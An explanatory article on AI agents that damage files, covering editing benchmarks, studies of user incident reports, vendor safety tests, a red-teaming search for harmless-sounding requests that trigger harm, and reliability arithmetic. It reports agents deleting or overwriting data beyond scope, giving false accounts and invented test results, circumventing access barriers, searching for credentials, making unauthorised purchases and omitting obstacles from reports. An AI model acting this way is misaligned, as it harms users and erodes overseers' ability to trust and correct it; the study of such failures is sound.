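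The programs can also detect errors only in the content they parse. Microsoft Research says they deliberately ignore superficial formatting and style, which is reasonable for a ledger but less so for a contract if other contracts refer to its numbering. Philippe Laban, one of the researchers, told IT Brew that the figures "do not reflect business outcomes or user satisfaction". They measure how much content survived, and a user could be satisfied with a corrupted document until someone found the error.

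The experiment also lacks a human comparison, so it can't show whether the models did worse than people would. One Hacker News commenter argued that a person who had to retype a whole document from memory would do worse than 25%. That may be true, but people don't edit that way. Human offices do corrupt documents, though. Another commenter, who had worked in the US Navy's bureaucracy, recalled that corrected mistakes reappeared in later drafts because staff pasted in text from their own old copies.

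### Results since April

DELEGATE-52's results cover models released up to March 2026, and scores had risen quickly until then. After 20 edits, the November 2024 version of GPT 4o scored 14.7%, while GPT 5.4, released sixteen months later, scored 71.5%. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models. Nobody appears to have published DELEGATE-52 scores for them, but they are likely to score higher.

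Newer tests of a different kind show that the problem persists. In *The Last Mile Is the File*, Wu and Wu (2026) gave three agents, including Codex with GPT-6 Sol, 170 editing tasks on spreadsheets, presentations and documents. Their test, OfficeEditBench, checks whether the agent made the requested change and left the rest of the file alone. Each task starts from a fresh file, so the test doesn't measure decay over many edits, and its scores aren't comparable with DELEGATE-52's.

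On the 50 easiest tasks, Codex made the requested change every time, but eight of its files failed the full check. All eight were spreadsheets in which a hidden sheet called Lists had become visible. The fault was minor, and the workbooks probably still worked, but a user who had asked for changes to certain cells would have had no reason to check another sheet.

Other errors on OfficeEditBench were more serious. According to the benchmark's operator, another agent, WorkBuddy, replaced a formula for an average with its current value. The number was correct at the time but would no longer update when the data changed. In a document, WorkBuddy changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance, as requested, but also dropped the condition that the supplier must first send a valid invoice.

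None of the agents passed any of the 50 hardest tasks, each of which involved a spreadsheet, a presentation and a document. These failures are limited evidence of unwanted changes, because no agent made all the requested changes in any of those tasks either. The check may also be too strict. All 49 sets of readable files from Codex failed the test for unrelated text in documents, and Wu and Wu acknowledge that a check for exact wording can reject legitimate alternatives. They had not yet had people independently review the results.

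The *DocOps* test (July 2026) identifies two similar problems. In "destructive editing", an agent makes the requested change but breaks formulas, bookmarks or heading levels. In the other, the agent loses track of the whole document during a series of edits, so pages end up in the wrong order or old material remains in the final version. *WordEval* (November 2026) tests eight agents on Microsoft Word files. Many had trouble with single operations, and even the strongest scored lower when it had to combine several edits in one document.

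## What two studies of reported damage found

DELEGATE-52 and OfficeEditBench measured damage to files that researchers had prepared, while two other studies examined users' reports of accidents on their own computers. Zhong and colleagues, whose collection supplied several of the earlier examples, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) examined 16,586 issues, which are users' public problem reports on the code-hosting site GitHub, and confirmed 547 safety failures.

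Both studies found serious damage, much of it permanent. Neither can show how often agents cause such damage, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

### Damage in 290 public reports

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports published between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. They left out duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels.

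Of the reports, 158 describe an incident with confirmed harm, 49 describe a demonstrated attack, and 83 describe a weakness that had not yet caused harm. The table covers the 207 incidents and attacks, and each row leaves out reports that lacked the information needed for that row.

| Question | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Overwrote files 44%, deleted them 39%, leaked secrets such as passwords 17% |
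| Was there harm outside the project folder? | Yes 42% |
| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When did the user notice? | Immediately 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, only partly 17%, not at all 23% |

Overwriting is reported slightly more often than deletion, although the best-known accidents are deletions. In one report, Gemini CLI read part of a large file and then overwrote the whole file with that part. It made the loss worse by trying to repair it with `git checkout`, which can replace files with the versions last saved in Git.

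A sandbox around the project folder could have prevented some of the 42%, but most of the reported harm was inside that folder.

In 40% of cases the user could not fully recover, and in 68% the agent continued without noticing the damage. An agent can easily miss damage when every command succeeds. For example, Claude Cowork copied a set of legal documents from an iCloud folder and then deleted the originals. The files were empty placeholders that iCloud leaves on a computer when it keeps the contents online. The agent had copied 110 empty files, and deleting the originals destroyed the documents.

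Zhong and colleagues describe the 11% as lying. This group includes agents that invented test results or steps for recovering the data. The reports show that these statements were false, but can't show that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

### Mistakes by the model, the harness and the user

The researchers traced causes in all 290 reports. They found the model at fault in 168, the harness in 218 and the user's review of the agent's actions in 105. At least 96 reports involve both the model and the harness, since 168 + 218 − 290 = 96.

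The most common fault in the model, found in 130 reports, was an action that did not match what the user wanted. In 76 of these, the model pursued the wrong goal. For example, a user asked GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to rename a folder, and it deleted the folder along with a day's work. In 50 of the 130, the model had the right goal but the wrong scope. One user asked Copilot to delete the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code.

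In 27 reports the model used a tool incorrectly. A user described one such case in *Cursor Deleted my D Drive*, a post on Cursor's forum. The agent was trying to remove a stray folder called `US` with the Windows command `rmdir`, and it put one pair of quotation marks inside another. According to the agent's later explanation, the command ran on the top level of the D: drive instead. This explanation is more credible than most because the log showed attempts to delete folders there.

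The user lost more than 350 GB. They had switched on two Cursor settings that were supposed to protect files, but Cursor's staff replied that these covered only the built-in file tools. Most of the project was in Git, but the last manual backup of everything else was six weeks old. After more than 15 hours of recovery work, the user accepted the loss of 19 days of files that were not in Git.

Some accidents happen without any mistake by the model. One version of Cline, another coding agent, deleted the last file it had edited when a task finished, because its own code lacked a check. In a Claude Code case, the user interrupted the agent and the harness lost track of the current folder. The agent's next command, `rm -rf *`, was meant for a subfolder of build files but ran in the project's top folder.

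The 218 reports include complaints about safeguards that were too strict, so the larger number doesn't show that harnesses lose more files than models do. Some users, for example, reported only that Codex kept asking for approval after they had chosen "Allow every time". Of the 105 reports involving users, 80 concerned people who let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts.

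### Instructions lost when a session is summarised

Zhong and colleagues counted 56 reports in which the model failed to follow an instruction. In 38 the model ignored the instruction, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of its prompt, with some reports counted under both. In one of those 28, a user had restricted what Claude Code could do with Git. After the harness summarised a long session, the agent copied changes from the wrong branches and rewrote the project's history without permission.

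It is hard to tell from a user's report which of the two happened, since agents also break rules that are still in the conversation. Chen (2026) tested the effect of the summary directly in *Governance Decay*. Each of nine tasks began with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, followed by some ordinary work and then a request to do something that would break the rule. Seven models tried each task three times with the full conversation and three times with a summary in its place. A program checked whether the final tool call broke the rule.

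No model broke a rule when it had the full conversation. After the conversation was summarized, the models broke rules 30% of the time on average, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for two others. Chen also had other models judge whether 81 of the summaries had kept the rule. The agents broke none of the 18 rules that had been kept and 40% of the 63 that had not.

A further test with GLM-5.1 makes it fairly clear that the missing rule caused the violations. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out, and never when Chen put it back into the same summary. GLM-5.1 also did badly with summaries written by another model, DeepSeek, so its good result in the main test came from writing better summaries.

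The increase in violations also depended on the kind of rule. It was 67 percentage points for a rule that emails must be in English, but only 14 for a rule against deleting tables in a production database. Models often refuse to delete such tables without being told, whereas nothing else in the conversation would lead them to guess that emails must be in English. An instruction such as "Leave the invoices alone" is more like the rule about English.

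The 30% figure is probably too high for most real sessions. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, and in a separate test the violation rate fell from 28% to 7% when the word limit rose from 15 to 300. The final request also asked outright for the forbidden action. A user who wants the invoices left alone is unlikely to ask for their deletion an hour later, so the agent would have to think of deleting them itself.

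Whether a rule stays in force after the conversation is summarised can depend on where the user puts it. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, rules in the main instruction file at the top of the project stay in force. Rules attached to particular subfolders or file types do not, because the harness loads them into the conversation and then summarises them with everything else. Chen found that adding the rule back after every summary, which took about 47 tokens, eliminated violations.

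This may not be enough in longer sessions. Cursor already keeps users' rules out of the summary, but its staff acknowledge in *CRITICAL*, a thread on the company's forum, that models can still follow the rules less well after summarization. They suggest splitting long jobs into shorter sessions or repeating the important rules.

### 547 failures reported on GitHub

Al Hasan and Biswas took their 16,586 issues from the GitHub pages of 13 AI coding systems, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, leaving 789. People then read these and removed setup problems, feature requests and bugs that had done no wider harm. The remaining 547 are 3.3% of the issues collected, a figure that doesn't measure how likely an agent is to do damage.

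The studies cover more than damage to files. In one case, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a 35 MB dataset. The agent chose a database costing $375 a month and created other, unnecessary services without warning the developer, who found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

The researchers graded the severity of each of the 547 failures from 1 to 5 and rated 326 (60%) as high or critical. Of these, 176 were severe but recoverable with a lot of manual work, and 150 involved immediate and irreversible harm. Users lost data in 170 of the 547 cases (31.1%). One agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code over eight hours and added 555 lines that did not work.

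More than 65% of the failures happened while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the risk of a catastrophic failure rises directly with the agent's freedom to change things. The 65% figure does not establish this. If these tasks also make up 65% of what people ask agents to do, they are no more likely to go wrong than other tasks. The conclusion is still plausible, since an agent that can only read files can't delete them.

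The researchers acknowledge that they can't estimate the risk of each task. They do point out that failures were more often of high or critical severity in bug fixing (65.1%) and configuration (68.4%) than across all tasks (60%). These differences are small, and they concern only the severity of reported failures.

Their account of the causes is even weaker. They attribute 244 failures to the model giving the user's instructions too little priority, but the issues rarely include a full log. Some of the evidence is the agent's own explanation afterwards, which has the same problem as the "confession" at PocketOS. The researchers tried to separate the model's faults from those of the surrounding software in a sample of 15 failures and assigned nine to the model, a result they rightly call preliminary.

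### Why the reports can't give a failure rate

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = sessions × chance of an accident per session × chance that someone reports the accident

The same number of reports can come from very different accident rates. Suppose a product has 100 reports. If people used it for 10 million sessions and reported one accident in 100, there were 10,000 accidents, or one in every 1,000 sessions. If they used it for a billion sessions and reported one in ten, there were 1,000 accidents, or one in every million sessions.

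Comparisons between products have the same problem. Zhong and colleagues' collection has 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about Copilot. Claude Code may be more dangerous, but it may also have had more users doing riskier work, or users who were more likely to post on a public GitHub page. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute the concentration of their own cases in a few tools to popularity and busy issue trackers. Accidents that companies deal with internally hardly appear in either study.

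People can also report only the accidents they notice. Al Hasan and Biswas recorded 134 destructive operations but only 10 cases of corrupted data, whereas wrong content made up most of the better models' losses in DELEGATE-52. The tasks were very different, but the reports probably miss a lot of silent corruption. Similarly, the finding that 83% of users noticed immediately covers only accidents that came to light.

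The figures probably understate how often people recover from the accidents they notice. Someone who restores a file from Git in ten seconds has little reason to write about it. Others write before they know the outcome, as Jer Crane did when he described PocketOS's loss a day before Railway restored the data.

Mixing accidents with attacks and demonstrations changes the results too. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 events and separated those that hurt someone from those that only showed what could happen. Overall, 38% involved real harm. The share was 95% among the 92 failures without an attacker and under 2% among 285 research demonstrations and disclosed weaknesses. The overall figure therefore depends mainly on how many events of each kind the catalogue contains. Even the 95% figure is little guide to how often mistakes do harm, because people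 seldom publish near misses.

Kumar and colleagues compare their catalogue to NASA's collection of voluntary aviation reports, which comes with a warning that the reports can't be used to estimate how often something happens. They apply the same caution to a result that could be read as evidence for approval prompts. Among events in which a generative AI system acted, 54% of those with fully autonomous systems involved real harm, against 8% of those with systems that asked for approval. Only two cases in the second group did not come from research or disclosure, so the comparison is mostly between accidents and demonstrations.

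The accidents are difficult to count. Zhong and colleagues list *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* as one report, although they note that at least eight other users described similar losses. Two other entries in their list both describe Antigravity, Google's coding program, wiping a D: drive with `rmdir`, and may well refer to the same event. It can also be unclear whether an agent was responsible. In a later post in the Codex thread, someone reports that a friend's Documents folder on a Mac was emptied in September 2026, on the day the friend first used the Codex app, which did not have full access. The timing is suspicious, but it does not show which command emptied the folder.

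One well-documented report may be enough to show what can go wrong. Zhong and colleagues' list, which ends in March 2026, includes a case in which Claude Code followed Windows junctions while removing old worktrees and deleted folders from the user's profile. Six months later, a script that Claude Code wrote followed the junctions in Craig's mirror.

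## Testing models for destructive actions and training against them

Researchers can measure a failure rate in tests, where they know how many times the model attempted each task, but not from users' reports. OpenAI has run such tests on its coding models since November 2025, and it trains the models on similar situations. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead searched for harmless requests whose wording leads agents to do damage.

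Both methods use situations chosen to be difficult, so a score of 0.90 doesn't mean that one user in ten will lose data.

### When the user edits the same files

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), its tests began with the observation that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. Suppose an agent is halfway through reorganising `report.py` when the user corrects a date in it. The agent finds a line it did not write and runs `git checkout report.py` to get back to a known state. This restores the version last saved in Git and overwrites the user's correction, which Git has no copy of.

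OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5.1-Codex-Max not to revert a user's edits. A second model played the user and made conflicting edits while the coding model worked, and the coding model was rewarded for not reverting them. OpenAI repeated this training for GPT-5.2-Codex, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025). For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI also added text to the prompt in the command-line version of Codex so that the model would settle conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

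To check whether the training worked, OpenAI wrote a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. The table shows the scores it published in April and July 2026. Scores can range from 0 to 1, and 0.90 presumably means the model avoided damage in 90% of tasks.

| Model | Avoided destructive actions (April) | Undid exactly its own changes (April) | Kept the user's work while undoing (April) | Avoided overwriting (July) | Avoided overwriting and did the task correctly (July) |
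|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 | – | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | – | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | – | – | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | – | – | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The second and third columns of scores come from a harder test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). After a long session, the model has to undo its own changes and leave the user's in place. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on the first test, but it kept the user's work in only 8% of these tasks, a lower share than the model before it. It probably did worse because the harder test requires the model to remove something. OpenAI notes that destructive actions are particularly common when a model has to revert or clean up files in a workspace that other people or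 agents are still changing.

OpenAI therefore trained its agents to tell their own work from the user's. GPT-5.5 was much better than GPT-5.4 at undoing exactly its own changes (0.52 against 0.18), but only a little better at keeping the user's (0.57 against 0.53). GPT-5.5 still lost some of the user's work in 43% of these tasks.

### How the test changed with GPT-5.6

In July OpenAI said the first test measured whether a model could complete tasks without overwriting user changes and data deliberately placed in its way. What it was testing had also changed, because it had tested and released earlier models with extra cautionary instructions in the prompt but trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting even when the prompt lacked them, partly so that the model could work more independently. It is unclear whether GPT-5.5 still had the extra instructions in the July comparison. If it did, the prompt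 may explain some of the difference between the two models.

Sol overwrote data in 17% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 in 12%, so Sol did it about 40% more often.

The last column is a useful addition, because a model that did nothing at all would score 1.00 for avoiding damage. Sol finished the task correctly without overwriting anything 44% of the time. Among the tasks in which it overwrote nothing, it was therefore correct in

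0.44 / 0.83 ≈ 53%

The same calculation gives 50% for GPT-5.5. Sol was a little less likely than GPT-5.5 to leave the user's data alone, but when it did, it was a little more likely to get the work right.

Neither score is very relevant to the home folders that Sol deleted that month, because no user was editing the same files. OpenAI also went back to relying partly on the prompt with its later instruction about system variables.

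### Tests of the GPT-6 models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses other tests, and its safety and alignment chapters give no score for overwriting. One new test takes place in workplace software for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. OpenAI made the instructions ambiguous and included easily confused items, but left a safe way to finish every task. Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0.0%. Unauthorised purchases and other transactions were more common, at 38.0% for Sol and 6.8% for Astra.

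Another test resembles the start of the PocketOS accident. Each task begins just after the model has hit a barrier such as an "access denied" message. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get past the barrier in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the surrounding safeguards.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, as it had before the July release. Astra received 34 flags at severity level 3 or above, compared with 73 for Sol. But flags for searching for credentials became more frequent, and such a search preceded the deletion at PocketOS.

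Progress since then is less clear. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. OpenAI released the GPT-6.2 models in November. According to OpenAI's summary, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they are level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

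Anthropic has a similar test. AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that the final version of Claude Mythos attempted a destructive action in 0.3% of cases. This figure can't be compared directly with Sol's 2.9% because the tasks were different. In his review of the GPT-5.6 card, thezvi complained that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly run their detailed tests on their own models, and that changes in method often make new scores impossible to compare with previous ones. He suggested that the companies test each other's models.

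### Searching for requests that go wrong

OpenAI's tests start from situations its staff already knew were risky. Jones and colleagues instead used a program called AutoElicit, in which language models look for the risks. They studied computer-use agents, which operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. They started with 66 ordinary computer tasks from a collection called OSWorld.

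First, a model proposed a harm that an agent might plausibly cause during a task, and a small change to the request that would make the harm more likely. Three other models scored each proposal. The changed request had to sound like something a user would write, have a realistic safe interpretation, and not tell the agent to do the harmful thing. This produced 361 starting requests.

An agent then carried out each request on a real desktop system, and an evaluating model examined what had happened. If the agent had done no harm, a model reworded the request and the agent tried again, up to ten times. Every new wording had to pass the same checks.

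For tasks within the operating system, the search found a harmful run for 72.5% of the starting requests with Claude 4.5 Haiku, 81.6% with OpenAI's Operator and 85.0% with Claude 4.5 Opus. For tasks that involved several applications, the figures were 60.8%, 67.8% and 86.7%. For Haiku and Operator, the researchers counted only tasks in which five runs of the original request had caused no harm. They did not apply this filter to Opus, the most capable of these agents, so its higher figures don't show that it was the easiest to mislead.

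These percentages are also too high, because the evaluating model sometimes marked harmless runs as harmful. When three of the researchers checked a sample of the runs it had marked harmful, they agreed with its judgment on 79.5% of them. The correction was larger for Opus on the 30 operating-system requests that had led Haiku to do the worst damage. The success rate there fell from 93.3% to 56.7% after people checked every case. Most of the harm was limited. With Haiku, about one starting request in ten led to harm that the evaluator rated high or critical.

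Above all, the percentages show how often a search succeeded, which is very different from how often a request goes wrong. Between 69 and 86% of the successes needed at least one rewording. Suppose that each wording had an independent 12% chance of causing harm. The chance of at least one harmful run in ten attempts would be

1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 72%

which is about what the search achieved with Haiku. The real attempts were not independent, since each rewording drew on the results of the last, but a modest risk per request could clearly produce a high success rate.

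The wordings also led other models to cause harm. Jones and colleagues gave 117 confirmed requests to seven other agents, three times each. Between 35.0% and 53.8% of the requests caused harm at least once, depending on the agent. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet the figure was 41.0%, so between 14% and 41% of all its runs caused harm, depending on whether each of those requests went wrong in one, two or all three of its runs.

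### One request in two forms

Requests for a clean or tidy result were a common trigger, accounting for 100 of the 437 wordings that worked on Haiku (22.9%).

Here is an invented example. A Downloads folder contains two invoices and a scan of a passport, and the user writes, "Move the March invoices from Downloads to Archive." The agent runs

```
mv ~/Downloads/invoice-03-*.pdf ~/Archive/
```

and the scan stays where it is. Now suppose the user writes, "Move the March invoices from Downloads to Archive and leave Downloads clean." The agent may run a second command as well:

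```
mv ~/Downloads/invoice-03-*.pdf ~/Archive/
rm -rf ~/Downloads/*
```

The invoices are safe in Archive, but the passport scan is gone.

The second request would probably pass AutoElicit's checks, because people do write such requests, the wording has a safe interpretation (leave no duplicates behind), and it doesn't ask for a deletion. If the agent moved the invoices and stopped, the program might change the ending to "so that Downloads is clean for April" and try again. The program would record a success as soon as the agent deleted the scan.

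"Clean" describes how the folder should look at the end, and the quickest way to get that result is to empty it. Jones and colleagues conclude that agents don't reliably preserve data or limit the scope of their changes when the user hasn't stated these constraints.

A user who asks for a clean folder sometimes wants it emptied, which is why the study needed people to judge what the user had probably meant. An agent that moved the leftover files to the trash would satisfy both users who wanted the folder emptied and users who wanted to keep the files.

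The study also found harms other than deletion. In one case, the task was to create a restricted account for remote logins. After a slight change to the task's wording, the agent enabled password logins for the whole computer, which made every account easier to break into.

The 22.9% is not evidence that tidying is riskier than other work, because the researchers' models chose which wordings to try, with guidance about known weaknesses such as vague instructions. If many of the wordings they tried asked for tidiness, such requests would make up a large share of the successes even if tidying were no riskier than average.

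A user can still reduce the risk by naming the files to delete and adding "delete nothing else". But Jones and colleagues point out that users can't feasibly list every constraint, and that having to would defeat the purpose of giving instructions in ordinary language.

### What a score close to 1 would show

A score of 0.99 on a hard test would be good evidence that a model seldom does damage in situations like those in the test, but weaker evidence about other situations. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 when it had to work around the user's edits and 0.08 when it had to undo its own. Sol, the model that had deleted home folders in July, took no destructive actions in OpenAI's workplace test once it had instructions about when to ask for confirmation. But that test used email and sales software, where an agent has little opportunity to confuse two values of `$HOME`.

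In their study of harmless requests, Jones and colleagues count only harm that the agent pursued deliberately, judging where possible by its written reasoning. They exclude slips such as clicking Delete instead of Save. Deleting the wrong virtual machines, as Sol once did, would probably count, but the mistake with `$HOME` would not, so an agent could get a perfect score and still delete a home folder by accident.

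A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded cases where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags at level 3 than Sol, so test recognition that appears in the written reasoning does not explain the improvement. The models may also recognise tests without writing it down.

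Even in the situations tested, a model that scores 1.00 over a few hundred attempts could still fail often enough to matter in a product with millions of users.

### The cost of asking too often

An agent could avoid most unwanted deletions by asking before every command. In the workplace test, the instructions about confirmation reduced Sol's rate of unwanted outcomes of all kinds from 18.8% to 8.0%, but OpenAI did not publish how many more questions Sol asked. OpenAI also scores whether models ask for confirmation when they should, and Sol got 0.93 for general actions. A model that asked about everything might score even higher.

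Whether a question is worth asking depends on the risk:

time saved per question = chance of a mistake × time lost to the mistake × chance that the user catches it

Suppose a mistake would destroy 40 hours of work, and the user would always catch it if the agent asked before acting. If the chance of a mistake is 1 in 10,000, asking saves 14 seconds on average, which is less time than many people need to read a command and return to what they were doing. If the agent is about to delete a folder it did not create and the chance is 1 in 100, asking saves 24 minutes on average.

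Training a model to ask about everything could increase the damage, because people already switch off approval prompts to avoid answering them. The model therefore has to learn which actions are risky, and a reward for leaving the user's files alone does not teach it when it can act without asking.

A model that asks for permission also has to wait for the user's answer. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity tasks that tempted it to exceed the permitted scope, and OpenAI includes the results in the Astra card. Astra often asked the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated.

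## Why a high success rate does not make the next action certain

Suppose an agent does damage in one action out of 10,000, a success rate of 99.99%. A single command will almost certainly be fine, but damage becomes much more likely over weeks of work. The success rate is also an average, so the risk from the agent's next command may be far higher or lower.

### Small risks over many actions

If p is the chance that an action does damage, the chance that it does none is 1 − p. When the actions are independent, the chance that n of them in a row do no damage is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

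P(at least one damaging action in n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1/10,000:

| Number of actions | Chance of at least one damaging action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident, the average number of accidents over 10,000 actions is one. The chance of having any is only 63%, because some users have two or more and others have none. A user who gives an agent ten tasks a day, each taking 100 actions, reaches 10,000 actions in ten working days. Even after 9,999 harmless actions, the next one still carries a risk of 1 in 10,000.

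People often apply similar arithmetic to the steps of a single task. In the usual example, given in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has less than an even chance of getting 69 steps right in a row. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 80% becomes 64%, but calls the evidence for this rule of thumb only suggestive.

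Real tasks don't follow the rule closely. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, gave 19 models jobs in simulated online services, first singly and then in chains of up to 20. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single jobs. If its errors were independent, it would pass about 35% of the longest chains (0.949²⁰), but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checks only the last job and the earlier jobs that matter to it. A model that does well early in a chain also tends to do well later. But *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that reliability falls faster than independent errors predict, so the pattern probably depends on the tasks and how researchers grade them.

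An agent can also recover from many mistakes. If it breaks a program with a bad edit, it can often fix the program ten steps later and still finish the task. But if it deletes a folder that has no copy, it cannot get the files back. For destructive actions, the chance of even one failure therefore matters more than the chance of finishing the task.

### What a clean record can prove

In practice nobody knows p and has to estimate it from tests. Imagine that an agent has taken 3,000 test actions without doing any damage. The true rate might be zero, but a small positive rate would often produce the same clean record. To see how large the rate could plausibly be, find the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

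(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

By the rule of three, a test of 3,000 actions with no accidents puts an upper bound of 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, on the accident rate with 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were any higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would have no accidents. But at a rate of 1 in 1,000, a user whose agent takes 1,000 actions a day would have one accident a day on average, and a clean test of this size can't rule that out.

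An agent must complete 30,000 actions without a mistake to bring the upper bound on its error rate down to 1 in 10,000, and three million to reach 1 in a million. Aviation has the same problem on a larger scale. The US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). To demonstrate this by testing alone, an aircraft maker would need three billion flight hours without such an error.

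The bound is deliberately pessimistic. Laplace's older rule gives a best guess instead. If every value of p seemed equally likely before the test, the chance that the next action fails after n successes and no failures is 1/(n + 2). After 3,000 successes this is about 0.03%, a third of the bound, and it stays above zero however many actions succeed. The assumption that all rates are equally likely is arbitrary, and someone with good reasons to trust the agent could start by assuming a lower failure rate.

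Both rules require independent trials that are similar to future use. Repeating the same few tasks doesn't provide them. Wan and colleagues ran each model 55 times in the part of their test with the longest chains, but these were five runs in each of eleven simulated worlds. They estimate that treating all 55 as independent would have made the margin of error about half as wide as it should be. The correct 90% interval for GPT-5.5's 72.7% is 45.5% to 90.9%.

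A clean record is also specific to the model and setup that produced it. Bruno Lemos had never lost a database with any earlier model, which was decent evidence about those models but much weaker evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Failures that cluster

An average failure rate of 1 in 10,000 actions could mean that every action carries the same small risk. It could also mean that 99% of actions carry no risk and the other 1%, such as deletions in folders full of junctions, go wrong once in 100 times. An agent of either kind would get the same score in a large test. But a user who works only in such folders would have a 63% chance of an accident after 100 actions with the second kind, compared with 10,000 actions with the first, and most other users of the second kind would never have an accident.

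Researchers can check whether failures cluster on particular tasks by giving an agent the same task several times. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. In its tests, agents handled requests from simulated customers of a shop or an airline, and a program then compared the company's database with the correct result. GPT-4o, then among the best models, succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, but its chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task was only about 25%. If every task had been equally risky, the second figure would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%, so the agent must have been fairly dependable on some tasks and poor on others.

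In tests from 2026, Wan and colleagues gave 19 models five attempts at each job. When one success was enough to pass, the models scored between 85.4 and 92.3%. When all five attempts had to succeed, they scored between 42.2 and 86.1%, so counting a single success hides large differences in consistency. That measure suits someone who can discard bad attempts, but an agent that deletes files or sends payments usually can't try again.

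Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task and scored consistency as

consistency = (2 × share of attempts that succeeded − 1)²

A task scores 1 for consistency if the model always succeeds or always fails, and only 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five. Consistency stayed modest even in the newer models. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models find more ways to attempt the same task.

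This may be changing with newer models. The table compares *AgentLens* (2026), *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) and *cua-speedrun* (2026), which each include a test with five attempts per task.

| Test | Model | Tasks | Always passed | Sometimes passed | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentLens* | GLM-5.1 | 32 | 15 | 16 | 1 |
| *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* | Claude Sonnet | 87 | 12 | 12 | 63 |
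| *cua-speedrun* | GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 42 | 2 | 6 |

The models were tested on different tasks, so the rows don't rank them, and *AgentLens* chose GLM-5.1 expecting its results to vary. Still, Astra was very consistent. It passed 87% of single attempts, and it passed 84% of tasks on all five attempts. If its chance had been 87% on every task, it would have passed only about half of them all five times.

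Astra's remaining failures were mostly repeatable. Repeatable failures are easier than random ones for developers to study and for users to learn to avoid. But somebody who happens to give Astra one of those six tasks has a close to zero chance of success, even though its average success rate is 87%.

Small changes in an agent's environment can also affect its results. When the researchers returned screenshots to Astra faster, the number of tasks with mixed results rose from two to five. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, made a more drastic change. A request to alter data returned an error that didn't show whether the alteration had gone through, as when a booking site crashes after the customer clicks "Pay". An agent that repeats the request without checking may buy two tickets.

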